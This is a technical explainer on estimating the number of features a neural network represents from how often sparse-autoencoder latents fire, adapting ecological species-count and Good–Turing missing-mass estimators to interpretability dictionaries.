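# Estimating how many features a neural network has from how often the known ones fire

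## Features, dictionaries and the question of how many are missing

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. Many of them describe a network's internal state as a mixture of *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script" or "this line of code contains an error". To identify these features, they often train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, which produces a list of candidates that can have tens of millions of entries. The list is incomplete, and nobody knows how many features are missing. Ecologists have long had the same problem when counting species, and linguists when counting the words an author knew. Both estimate how many they have not seen from how often they have seen the others, and their formulas partly apply to sparse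 autoencoders.

### What a feature is

A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called the *activation vector*, which later layers use to compute their own. An activation vector holds much of what the network has extracted from the text so far, but its raw numbers are opaque to humans, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

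Reading the numbers one at a time does not help much. In many layers each number is the output of a single *neuron*. Some neurons in image-recognition networks stand for something recognisable, such as a curve, but this seems to be rare in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) analysed a very small language model and found one neuron that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

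So researchers look for *directions* instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers of the vector at once, and a feature is present to the extent that its pattern is mixed into the activation. Word vectors supplied an early example: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the general case as a sum. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with strengths a₁, a₂, a₃, and their directions are w₁, w₂, w₃, then the activation vector is

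x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

On any one token nearly all of the strengths are zero, because most properties a network can represent are absent from most text.

The term "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues weigh three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. The second, properties that people understand, would leave out, say, a chemical structure that a protein-folding network has learned but no chemist has yet described. They settle loosely on the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that it is slightly circular. Estimating how many features are missing requires a definition that includes those nobody has found. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, whether or not anyone has found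 it, and N is the total number of features.

### More features than dimensions

A network can have more features than its activation vector has dimensions, so the length of that vector is not an upper limit on N. It would be if every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, but features can also lie along directions that are almost at right angles, and the number of such directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Researchers call storing features this way *superposition*. It causes interference, because when one feature is present, others whose directions lie slightly towards it also appear faintly present. Rarer features interfere with each other less often, so superposition does less harm.

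Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

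One might still hope that the length of the vector, D, sets some looser limit. It does, but the limit depends on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues borrow a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If every feature is active on a share p of tokens, the result requires roughly

D ≥ constant × N × p × log(1/p).

With D fixed, lowering p from one token in a thousand to one in a million raises the ceiling on N about five-hundredfold. Language models seem to have features that rare. Elhage and colleagues note that these models have information about people with only a modest public presence, including the researchers themselves, whose names presumably make up less than one token in a million. They also warn that the link between the theorem and their toy network is not entirely straightforward, and real features differ enormously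 in frequency. The size of the network therefore gives no usable total, and how often features fire matters much more.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces latents

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to recover the directions and strengths in the sum above from many activation vectors. Researchers first run the network over a large body of text and collect its activations, then train a two-layer model on them. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations.

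The first layer, the *encoder*, has M units, and M is usually much larger than D. Each unit multiplies the activation vector by its own set of weights, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. The outcome, z, is the unit's activation on that token, and the unit *fires* when z is above zero. The second layer, the *decoder*, gives each unit a direction v of its own and rebuilds the activation vector as

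x̂ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_M v_M,

where b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all the weights so as to keep two things small together: the squared distance between x and x̂, and the sum of the z values times a constant. Without the second term the model could use thousands of units on every token. With it, most units are silent most of the time. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe another common design that drops the penalty and simply keeps the K largest activations on each token.

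The units are the *latents*, the whole trained model is a *dictionary*, and M is its *width*. People learn what a latent stands for by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly, or by having a language model read them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. One latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the dictionary's training used only text. Another fired on mistakes in computer code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but did not fire on typing errors in ordinary English.

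Many papers, including Templeton and colleagues', call latents "features", but the difference matters when estimating how many features are missing. Latents are the units of a dictionary, while features belong to the network under study. A latent may match one feature, cover several related ones, or catch only part of one. The number of latents, called the dictionary's width, is also not an estimate of N, because researchers choose it before training starts. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons, and Templeton and colleagues chose widths of about 1, 4 and 34 million for the same layer of Sonnet.

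Reconstruction quality doesn't tell us how many features are missing either. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. The unexplained share of the variance is not the share of features still to find, since a handful of common features could leave the same gap as millions of rare ones. Some of the gap may not even come from missing features, because the penalty on the z values makes latents fire more weakly than they should. Even a complete dictionary trained this way would therefore reconstruct the activations imperfectly.

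### Why the total matters

The wish for a complete list of features came out of safety research. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Tests on particular inputs cannot give that confidence, because the dangerous input may be one that nobody tried. They argued that a list of all the model's features might provide it, since researchers could then make statements about every basic unit of the model's computation and go some way towards showing that no mechanism of a given kind exists. The list would also help with "unknown unknowns", the problems nobody had thought to look for.

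A claim about all features fails if a single relevant one is missing, so the list needs a test of completeness. In a network without superposition, counting the neurons would be enough. Elhage and colleagues saw that an SAE-style search for directions has no test this simple, because the searcher has to decide how many directions to look for. Two years later, Templeton and colleagues had 34 million latents but no estimate of how many features there were, and they did not know how they could tell whether they had them all. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with the methods of the time would take far more computing power than training Sonnet had.

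That ambition has since become much less of a priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term programme of fully understanding networks by decomposing them, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

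What a dictionary leaves out still matters after this change. Peng and colleagues concede that SAEs have often done worse than simpler methods when the user already knows which concept to detect or to steer a model towards. They recommend SAEs for finding concepts that nobody can name in advance, such as the property of a headline that makes people click on it or an unsuspected cue that biases a model's answers. Such a search can find only concepts that have a latent. If it finds nothing, the user would want to know whether the dictionary covers nearly everything or a small fraction.

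### Three questions about what is missing

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he could expect from two more years. Corbet had caught 118 species exactly once and 74 exactly twice. Counts of rarely caught species like these are the informative ones for estimating how many remain. If a collector has caught nearly every species dozens of times, there are probably few left to find, but if a large share turned up only once, catching them was partly luck and there must be others just as rare that were missed. Fisher estimated that Corbet would find about 75 new species. Statisticians later applied the same reasoning to Shakespeare's vocabulary, treating words he used once like butterflies caught once.

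To carry this over to a dictionary, let latents play the part of species and let each token on which a latent fires be a sighting. But "how many are missing?" can then mean three different things:

(a) Which latents of this dictionary have not yet fired in the sample of text?

(b) Which features of the network have no latent in this dictionary?

(c) Which features would further training runs find?

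A birdwatcher with a printed field guide has all three problems. The birdwatcher has not yet seen some of the guide's birds that live in the valley. The valley also has birds that the guide omits. Other guides would include some of these, but perhaps not all.

The estimators apply directly to the question about silent latents, because its circumstances are close to Corbet's. The text is a sample, more text is a larger sample, and a latent that has not fired so far may fire later. In Templeton and colleagues' widest dictionary, about 65% of the latents did not fire in 10 million tokens, and nobody can tell from that alone which of them are useless and which fire only on rare subjects. The estimate cannot exceed the width of the dictionary, a safeguard that ecologists lack.

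If the dictionary has no latent for a feature, no amount of text will reveal that feature. Such features exist. Sonnet, for instance, could name every London borough, but the widest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Estimating the number of missing features from how often latents fire requires an assumption about how the two are related. One possible assumption is that the frequencies of found and missing features all lie on one smooth curve, so the part of the curve for found features determines the rest.

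For the question about further training runs, each draw is a whole trained dictionary instead of a single token, much as an ecologist might treat each visit to a forest as one sample. Training more dictionaries is worthwhile because two that differ only in their *seed*, the random number that sets a training run's starting weights, do not end up with the same latents. The estimators then require training runs to behave like independent samples from one fixed pool of features, which is a strong assumption to make about an optimisation procedure.

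Wider dictionaries make missing features harder to count. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger dictionaries with no counterpart among the nearest latents of the smallest, which looks like a discovery of new features. But a single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the widest. Whether that is ten new features or one old feature divided more finely depends on the definition of a feature. Some features may also be absent from every run. Templeton and colleagues suspect that networks spread some features over several layers, and repeated training on one layer would not capture these properly. The number of features that further runs would find can therefore be much smaller than the number a given dictionary lacks.

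All three questions presuppose that features are separate and in principle countable, which researchers dispute. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Templeton and colleagues think it quite plausible that some features are continuous shapes in the space of activations, in which case there may be no definite number of features.

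## Turning activations into a table of counts

Estimates of how many latents remain unseen start from a short table of how many latents fired exactly once in a sample of text, how many fired exactly twice, and so on. Making the table is mostly counting, but a few choices can change the result a good deal.

### From text to counts

We run the network on a sample of n tokens and pass the activation vector at each token through the dictionary's encoder. This gives a grid with one row per token and one column per latent. We decide for each cell whether the latent fired, then add up the firings in each column. Finally, we count the columns that share each total, so f1 is the number of latents that fired once, f2 is the number that fired twice, and so on. This last step discards the identity of each latent, which the estimators don't use.

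Take an invented dictionary of 12,000 latents and a sample of 100,000 tokens. Suppose, for simplicity, that the tokens are independent of one another, as they nearly would be if each came from a different document. In this sample 8,000 of the latents fire at least once:

| Times fired | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of latents | 4,000 | 900 | 500 | 350 | 270 | 220 | 185 | 5,575 |

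The number in the zero column is the width minus the number of latents seen. We do not know how many of those 4,000 latents would fire in a larger sample.

### Which activations count as firings

The simplest rule counts a latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero. Bricken and colleagues (2023) used this rule, as did *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a collection of dictionaries for the Qwen language models. But dictionary designs differ in which activations they set to zero. In the original design, even the faintest positive activation counts. Another design keeps only the K largest activations on each token, so the same activation may count on one token and not on the next. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a third design, JumpReLU, in which training sets a separate threshold for each latent and any activation below it becomes zero. Counts from dictionaries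 of different designs are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same layer of the same network.

If the aim is only to predict which latents will ever have a positive activation, every firing is genuine. But the counts are often used as a proxy for how often the features behind the latents occur, and then they can be too high or too low.

A false firing happens when a latent is active but the property it stands for is absent. Bricken and colleagues checked for this in a latent that responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their tokens. When the latent fired, the token was in Arabic script 81% of the time. The share was 98% when the latent was strongly active and 25% when it was barely active.

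A few stray firings hardly change the count for a latent that fires thousands of times, but they can add latents to the table that should have a count of zero. Suppose 1,000 of the 12,000 latents in the example stand for things that never come up in the sample, and each fires by mistake on one token in 500,000. On average, about 164 of them will fire once, 16 twice and one three times. These latents would make up 18% of the table's singletons (latents seen exactly once) but only 3% of those seen twice, and extra singletons raise estimates of the total.

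A higher threshold removes many false firings, but also some genuine weak ones. No single threshold suits every latent, because their activations differ in scale. The K-largest design helps by setting most weak activations to zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) wrote simple text patterns to predict when latents would fire. The share of firings these patterns predicted was over 1.5 times as large in K-largest dictionaries as in the original design, with only slightly lower precision, which suggests that K-largest dictionaries have fewer stray firings. It is worth building the table at several thresholds with any design, because if f1 changes a lot between thresholds, so will any estimate that relies on it.

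The opposite error is a missed firing, where the property is present but its latent does not fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, searched 2 million tokens for passages on which a given latent fired. They showed 15 of these to a language model and had it write ten new passages of the same kind. A latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages on which it fires. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million.

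Some latents did much worse than average. Of 1,347 latents from a million-wide dictionary that an automated test rated as having a clear meaning, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. The language model might have written unsuitable passages, so the researchers showed people 62 passages on which the intended latent had not fired. People judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages on which the latent had fired.

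These figures leave out the rarest latents, for which the search found fewer than 15 passages. Tian and colleagues also dropped latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own passages. Together the two filters removed 79% of the latents at the largest width. The miss rate of rare latents is therefore unknown, although these latents matter most for f1.

If every latent missed the same share of its firings at random, the effect on the table would be small. With a sensitivity of 0.86, the table from 100,000 tokens would look like an error-free table from 86,000. But misses can depend on context. The Arabic latent failed on several instances of the prefix "al-", and each time another latent for Arabic script fired instead. If there is some context where another latent always fires in its place, a latent will look rarer than its feature is, however large the sample.

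Outside a few easy cases such as Arabic script, nobody can check whether a feature is actually present when a latent fires. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. It matches each latent to its closest feature and records how often each is active without the other.

### Tokens or documents

The estimators assume independent draws, so that a latent's firing on one token says nothing about the next. Text is not like that. An article on beekeeping may set off a beekeeping latent ten times, and the next thousand articles not once. Here are three invented latents in a sample of four documents:

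| Latent | Firings in documents A, B, C, D | Tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Semicolons | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Latin mottoes | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Counting tokens makes the beekeeping feature look as well established as the semicolon feature, although it fired in only one document. It is a singleton when counted by documents, which is a fairer description because it probably wouldn't have fired in four other documents. Token counts therefore give too few singletons and make the sample look more complete than it is.

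Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how firings cluster for the 1,000 most active latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B. If tokens were independent, a latent with firing frequency p would fire in runs of 1/(1 − p) tokens on average, or about 1.05 for a latent active on 5% of tokens. The average run grew from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 deeper in the network. Shuffling the tokens across the whole corpus shortened the runs to the length expected under independence. Shuffling them only within each text left runs of 1.1 to 1.3 tokens, so part of the clustering comes from latents that are common in some texts and rare or absent in others.

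The effect also extends beyond a single sentence. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tracked the signal along a latent's direction after the latent had fired. It faded more slowly in real documents than in text made by joining sentences from different documents. Neither study covers the very rare latents that fill the first columns of the table, but a latent for an unusual subject probably clusters more than one for punctuation.

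Shuffling the tokens before counting does not change the totals. Bricken and colleagues drew 250 tokens from each text and shuffled them for training, but a table made from such a sample would still contain up to 250 related tokens from a single text.

Counting documents is safer. Each latent is counted at most once per document, so n is the number of documents and p is the share of them in which the latent fires. The documents should be cut to equal length, since longer ones activate more latents. Counting documents makes n much smaller, because 100,000 tokens make only 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each. False firings also matter more, because one stray activation in a document counts as much as fifty genuine ones.

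A third option is to record a single token from each text. The Qwen Team did this for a different purpose, comparing tests of language models by which latents were active at the last token of each question. Tokens sampled this way are close to independent draws, but the network has to process a whole text to produce one row of the grid.

### What the frequencies look like

Researchers usually plot firing frequencies as a histogram on a logarithmic scale. Many of Bricken and colleagues' 2023 histograms had two humps. In one dictionary, the humps lay around one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. People could make sense of nearly all the latents in the more frequent group but almost none in the rarer one. The researchers called the rarer group the *ultralow density cluster* and concluded that it was a by-product of training the dictionary and not a property of the network.

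Neel Nanda's replication, which Bricken and colleagues published alongside their paper, found a similar cluster taking up more than half of the dictionary. Almost all of its latents responded to the same direction in the activations, and on one input 95% of them fired. With such a cluster, a single odd token can move much of a dictionary from the zero column to f1.

Dead latents never fire, but researchers usually call a latent dead if it has not fired for some fixed number of tokens, often 10 million. If tokens are independent, a latent of frequency p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), of not firing in n tokens. A latent that fires on average once per 10 million tokens therefore has a 37% chance of being called dead at that cutoff, and a higher chance if its firings are clustered. Longer samples make it easier to tell rare latents from dead ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder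 scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes latents that did not fire in over 250 million tokens, in a dictionary of 262,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. Each was the nearest neighbour of another latent and pointed in almost the same direction, so these dead latents look more like failed duplicates than detectors for rare subjects.

Early dictionaries had many dead latents. Templeton and colleagues reported 65% in their widest dictionary, and Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% when they took no countermeasures. Gao and colleagues cut this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 by making two changes to training. They initialized each latent to detect the same direction that it wrote into the reconstruction. They also added a term to the training objective that trained dead latents to predict the error left by the live ones.

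Dead latents are now largely a solved problem for language models. The Qwen Team report a negligible number in almost all their dictionaries, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports at most 3 among 16,384 at its recorded checkpoints. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) could train dictionaries with no dead latents for every language model they tried. But the settings that worked for GPT-2 left 72% of latents dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules.

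They traced the difference to the average activation vector, μ. With w for a latent's encoder weights, its value on activation vector x before any cut-off splits into a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

If the constant part is negative enough, no input can make the total positive. Simon and colleagues define γ as the size of μ relative to the typical variation around it, and derive the share of latents that start training in this state as Φ(−C/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 if the test uses 100,000 activation vectors. The share is almost zero at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3. In a K-largest dictionary with γ = 15, many more latents never rank among the K largest. Subtracting μ from all activations before training reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to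 under 5% for AlphaFold3.

More text will not make a latent fire if it is silent for this reason, so it differs from a butterfly species that is uncaught because it is rare. Some of the 4,000 silent latents in the invented table could be of this kind, and we cannot tell how many from the frequencies of the other 8,000.

Recent histograms also reflect deliberate choices in training. McDougall and colleagues plotted firing frequencies over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 51 million tokens, and found that most latents had low frequencies, with a long tail. Rarer latents tended to be slightly easier to interpret than common ones, whereas in 2023 the rarest group had been close to meaningless. But McDougall and colleagues had also penalised latents for firing too often, and a strong enough penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation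 with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) went further and fixed in advance how many tokens in each batch each latent may fire on, according to a curve that the researcher supplies. Firing counts under that rule would largely reproduce the curve.

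## Good–Turing: how often something new will appear

As a researcher runs more text through a dictionary, latents that have not yet fired will occasionally do so. The Good–Turing estimator predicts how often this will happen, using only the number of singletons from the table of counts. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, where codebreakers needed the probabilities of rare pieces of language. Good published it in 1953, and it became a standard tool well before anyone could explain why it worked so well, as Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) recount in *Besting Good–Turing*.

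### The derivation

In the classical setting, every draw shows exactly one kind, as when a collector nets one butterfly at a time. Each kind has an unknown probability p of appearing on a given draw, and these probabilities add up to 1. The *missing mass* is the total probability of the kinds still unseen after n draws, which is the probability that the next draw shows a new kind.

A kind with probability p stays unseen through n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does, it contributes p to the missing mass, and otherwise it contributes nothing. The expected missing mass is therefore the sum, over all kinds, of

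p(1 − p)ⁿ.

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because both the probabilities and the number of kinds are unknown. But the singletons give nearly the same sum. A kind is a singleton if it turns up on one of the n draws and on none of the other n − 1, which has probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n leaves the sum of

p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

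The terms of the two sums differ by a single factor of 1 − p. For a rare kind that factor is almost 1, and for a common kind both terms are practically zero once n is large. So the sums nearly agree, and

missing mass ≈ f1/n.

An example also shows this without algebra. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged ten birds: five sparrows, three robins, a heron and a kingfisher. If we set aside each bird in turn, only the heron and the kingfisher belong to species that would be new to someone who had seen only the other nine birds. Two draws in ten are therefore "new", which matches f1/n = 2/10. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) treats the estimator this way, as a *leave-one-out* estimate.

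### How large the error is

The leave-one-out view also explains why the estimate is slightly too high on average. Its expected value is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws, and one more draw can only lower that mass or leave it unchanged. The average excess is the sum of p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is never more than 1/n.

McAllester and Schapire proved this limit in 2000, together with a bound on how far a single estimate is likely to stray. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) restate both in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*. With probability greater than 1 − δ, the estimate lies within

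2/n + √(2 ln(3/δ)/n) × (1 + 2 ln(3n/δ))

of the missing mass, whatever the probabilities of the kinds. This guarantees that the error vanishes as the sample grows, but it is far too loose to serve as a margin of error. For 100,000 draws and 95% confidence it comes to 0.29.

Rajaraman and colleagues' own result is more useful. They show that for large n the mean squared error is approximately the expected value of

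(1/n) × [2f2/n + (f1/n)(1 − f1/n)],

which anyone can estimate from the table. They also placed the worst case, over all possible sets of probabilities, between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, proved that the lower figure is the right one. For 100,000 draws this makes the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) about 0.0025. That worst case occurs with roughly 117,000 equally likely kinds, where the missing mass is about 0.43, so even there the estimate is usually within 1% of the right value.

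Rajaraman and colleagues show that every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least about 0.25/n, so no estimator could reduce Good–Turing's worst-case typical error by much more than a third.

### When one token activates many latents

A dictionary does not fit the classical setting, because many latents fire on the same token. If an average of 50 latents fire per token in the invented table, the firing frequencies add up to 50, so they cannot be the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes.

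Firings on the same token are not independent draws, if only because a latent cannot fire twice on one token. Treating each firing as a separate draw anyway would give 5 million draws and an estimate of 900/5,000,000, or 0.00018, for the chance that the next firing comes from a new latent.

Statisticians call this kind of data *feature allocation*, where each unit has a set of properties instead of belonging to one kind. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) uses the simplest version, the *Bernoulli product model*. Applied to a dictionary, the model gives each latent its own probability p of firing on any token. Latents fire independently of one another and from token to token.

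The missing mass is still the sum of p over all unseen latents, but it is now the expected number of new latents on the next token. A latent still has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of staying silent on n tokens and probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ of firing exactly once, so the same derivation gives the same estimate, f1/n. For the invented table, this is 900/100,000, or 0.009, so we should expect about one new latent every 111 tokens.

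This number can exceed 1, unlike a probability. Ayed and colleagues applied the estimator to genetic variants in ten regions of the human genome, with each person as one unit. They estimated that the next person would show about 88 new variants after 20 people from the Yoruba population, and about 27 after 40. Similarly, if the units are documents and 1,500 of a dictionary's latents each appear in only one of 100 documents, the next document should show about 15 new latents.

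The error limits now depend on W, the average number of active latents per token, which equals the sum of all the firing frequencies. Ayed and colleagues prove that the bias is at most W/n and the mean squared error at most about 2W/n. They explain that the factor W arises because a problem with W active features per unit can consist of W unrelated classical problems, whose errors add up. With W = 50 and 100,000 tokens, the limit on the typical error is 0.03, which is too large to be useful for an estimate of 0.009.

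That limit allows for the worst possible frequencies, however, and the table shows that the actual ones are much kinder. An intermediate step in the proof gives a typical error of approximately

√(f1 + 2f2)/n,

which for 900 singletons and 500 latents seen twice is 0.0004, or about 5% of the estimate. Ayed and colleagues also derive a confidence interval that holds for every sample size and every set of frequencies. It needs only f1, f2 and the number of latents seen. For the invented table, the 95% interval runs from 0.0068 to 0.0147, or one new latent every 68 to 148 tokens. It is wider than the typical error would suggest because it relies on no approximations.

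In their simulations, the estimates were very close to the true missing mass. In one, 100,000 features had frequencies of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and after 1,000 units the missing mass averaged 4.04 and the estimate averaged 4.03. But Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) prove in *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* that every estimator has some set of frequencies for which its relative error does not converge to zero as the number of units grows.

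### Latents that fire together

The product model's weak point is its assumption that latents fire independently. A latent for Python code and a latent for indented lines will often fire on the same token. This dependence affects the margin of error of f1/n but not its average, because the expected value of a sum is the same whether or not its terms are related.

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, objects that earlier analyses "essentially" assume away the dependence they should capture. When an intelligence agency monitors phone calls to discover members of a network, the calls may plausibly be independent of one another, but the two people on a call are not. Eriksson therefore assumes only that the draws are independent and that no draw shows more than B kinds. Some such limit is necessary because, if all the animals lived in one cave, an expedition would find either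 none of them or all of them, and no earlier sample could predict which. Dictionaries that keep only the K largest activations on each token meet this limit by design, with B = K.

As an extreme case, suppose latents only fired in fixed blocks of 50. The 900 singletons would then come from 18 blocks, and the typical error would be √50 times as large, about 0.003, or a third of the estimate. Real latents presumably fire together much less consistently than this, but the 5% figure is probably too low.

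As a rough check, Eriksson treats dependence as negligible if few pairs of kinds first appeared on the same draw, compared with the number of kinds seen. A dictionary would probably fail this check. With 50 active latents per token, the first token accounts for 1,225 such pairs and the next few add hundreds each, while the whole invented sample contains only 8,000 latents. Failing the check does not prove that the error is large, and Eriksson considers measuring the error under strong dependence an open problem. With a dictionary, an easier way to measure it is to run another stretch of text and count the new latents.

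### Missing mass and missing number

The missing mass is the chance that the next observation will be something new. It can be tiny while the number of unseen things is enormous, so a value of 0.009 doesn't mean that the sample has found nearly everything. Eriksson explains the difference by imagining return expeditions of different lengths. The missing mass is the chance that an expedition that catches a single butterfly finds a new species, while the total number of species is how many an expedition would find if it never ended.

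The missing mass is 0.009 whether there are 90 unseen latents that each fire on 1 token in 10,000 or nine million that each fire on 1 token in a billion. In both cases, a new latent appears about every 111 tokens at first. With 90 latents, the discoveries would soon run out, but with nine million they would continue at nearly the same pace for hundreds of millions of tokens.

The sample is evidence against the first possibility. A latent with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 would fire ten times on average in 100,000 tokens, and the chance that it never fires is about 1 in 22,000. It is therefore extremely unlikely that 90 such latents would remain unseen. But the sample is much less informative about how rare the unseen latents might be, because a latent that fires once in a billion tokens and one that fires once in a trillion would almost certainly both be missing from it.

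For a dictionary, the number at least cannot reach nine million, because only 4,000 of its 12,000 latents are silent. If all 4,000 can fire, their average frequency is about 1 in 440,000. But 1,000 of them could equally well fire four times as often, with the other 3,000 dead. The missing mass is the same either way, since a dead latent contributes nothing to it.

The missing mass limits how many of the unseen latents can be common. If it is 0.009, at most 900 of them can fire at least once per 100,000 tokens, because the frequencies of any more would add up to over 0.009. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the limit is about 1,470. So we can be fairly confident that at least 2,500 of the 4,000 unseen latents are either dead or fire less than once per 100,000 tokens.

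### Newer estimators

Several recent papers improve on Good–Turing, though little of this helps with dictionaries. The most direct attempt is by Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*. They show that the expected missing mass equals the expected value of

f1/n − f2/C(n, 2) + f3/C(n, 3) − …,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of n, apart from a remainder that shrinks exponentially with n. Good–Turing keeps only the first term. Keeping all of them removes nearly all the bias, but the mean squared error stays about the same, because most of it comes from chance variation in the sample.

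Lee and Böhme therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidate formulas and keeps the best. For each sample, it searches for the formula with the lowest estimated mean squared error. They tested it on six distributions with 200 kinds each. The formulas' mean squared error averaged 74% of Good–Turing's with 100 draws, 77% with 200 and 84% with 400, so the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 8 to 14% smaller. Finding each formula took about seven minutes.

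The method did worst on the most uneven of the six distributions, in which the probability of a kind is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. Its mean squared error there was 103% of Good–Turing's with 100 draws, and 88% with 200 or 400. Lee and Böhme suspect that the search overfitted a poor guess about the unseen kinds. This is discouraging for dictionaries, since their features' firing frequencies are also very uneven.

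The expansion also applies to latents, because it requires only that each kind has the same chance of appearing on every draw. But for the invented table, its second term is 500 divided by about 5 billion, which changes the estimate of 0.009 by about 0.0000001. The genetic algorithm would need new error formulas, since the existing ones assume one kind per draw. Deriving them hardly seems worthwhile when processing somewhat more text would reduce the error just as much.

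*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) addresses very small samples, in which a few singletons more or less can change the estimate a lot. Its correction moves the estimate towards 0.5, and does so more strongly when singletons hold a larger share of the observed probability. In one constructed example, a language model was asked the same question 15 times and its answers were sorted into six meanings, three of which occurred once. The true missing mass was 0.210, Good–Turing estimated 0.200, and the corrected estimate was 0.204. This correction does not carry over to the expected number of new latents, because 0.5 is a natural point of maximum uncertainty for a probability but has no special meaning for an expected number that can be 0.009 or 15.

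Other work extends Good–Turing to kinds already in the sample. The total probability of all kinds seen exactly k times is about (k + 1)f_{k+1}/n, and dividing by f_k gives an estimate for each one. In the invented table, a latent seen once gets a frequency of about 1.1 in 100,000. These estimates become erratic at higher counts, where f_k is often 0 or 1. Han and colleagues instead use a method that first infers the overall spread of frequencies from all the counts together. Their method consistently beat Good–Turing on English text and on surnames from the US census. It treats the counts as independent Poisson variables, which is nearly right for rare latents under the product model. It could therefore help estimate how often a particular rare latent fires, which is a different task from estimating the missing mass.

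Yi considers the probability that the next draw is *similar* to something seen exactly k times. This would suit dictionaries, where several latents can be near-copies of each other. But the results only cover k ≥ 1, which excludes the unseen, and they assume one value per draw.

### Deciding whether to run more text

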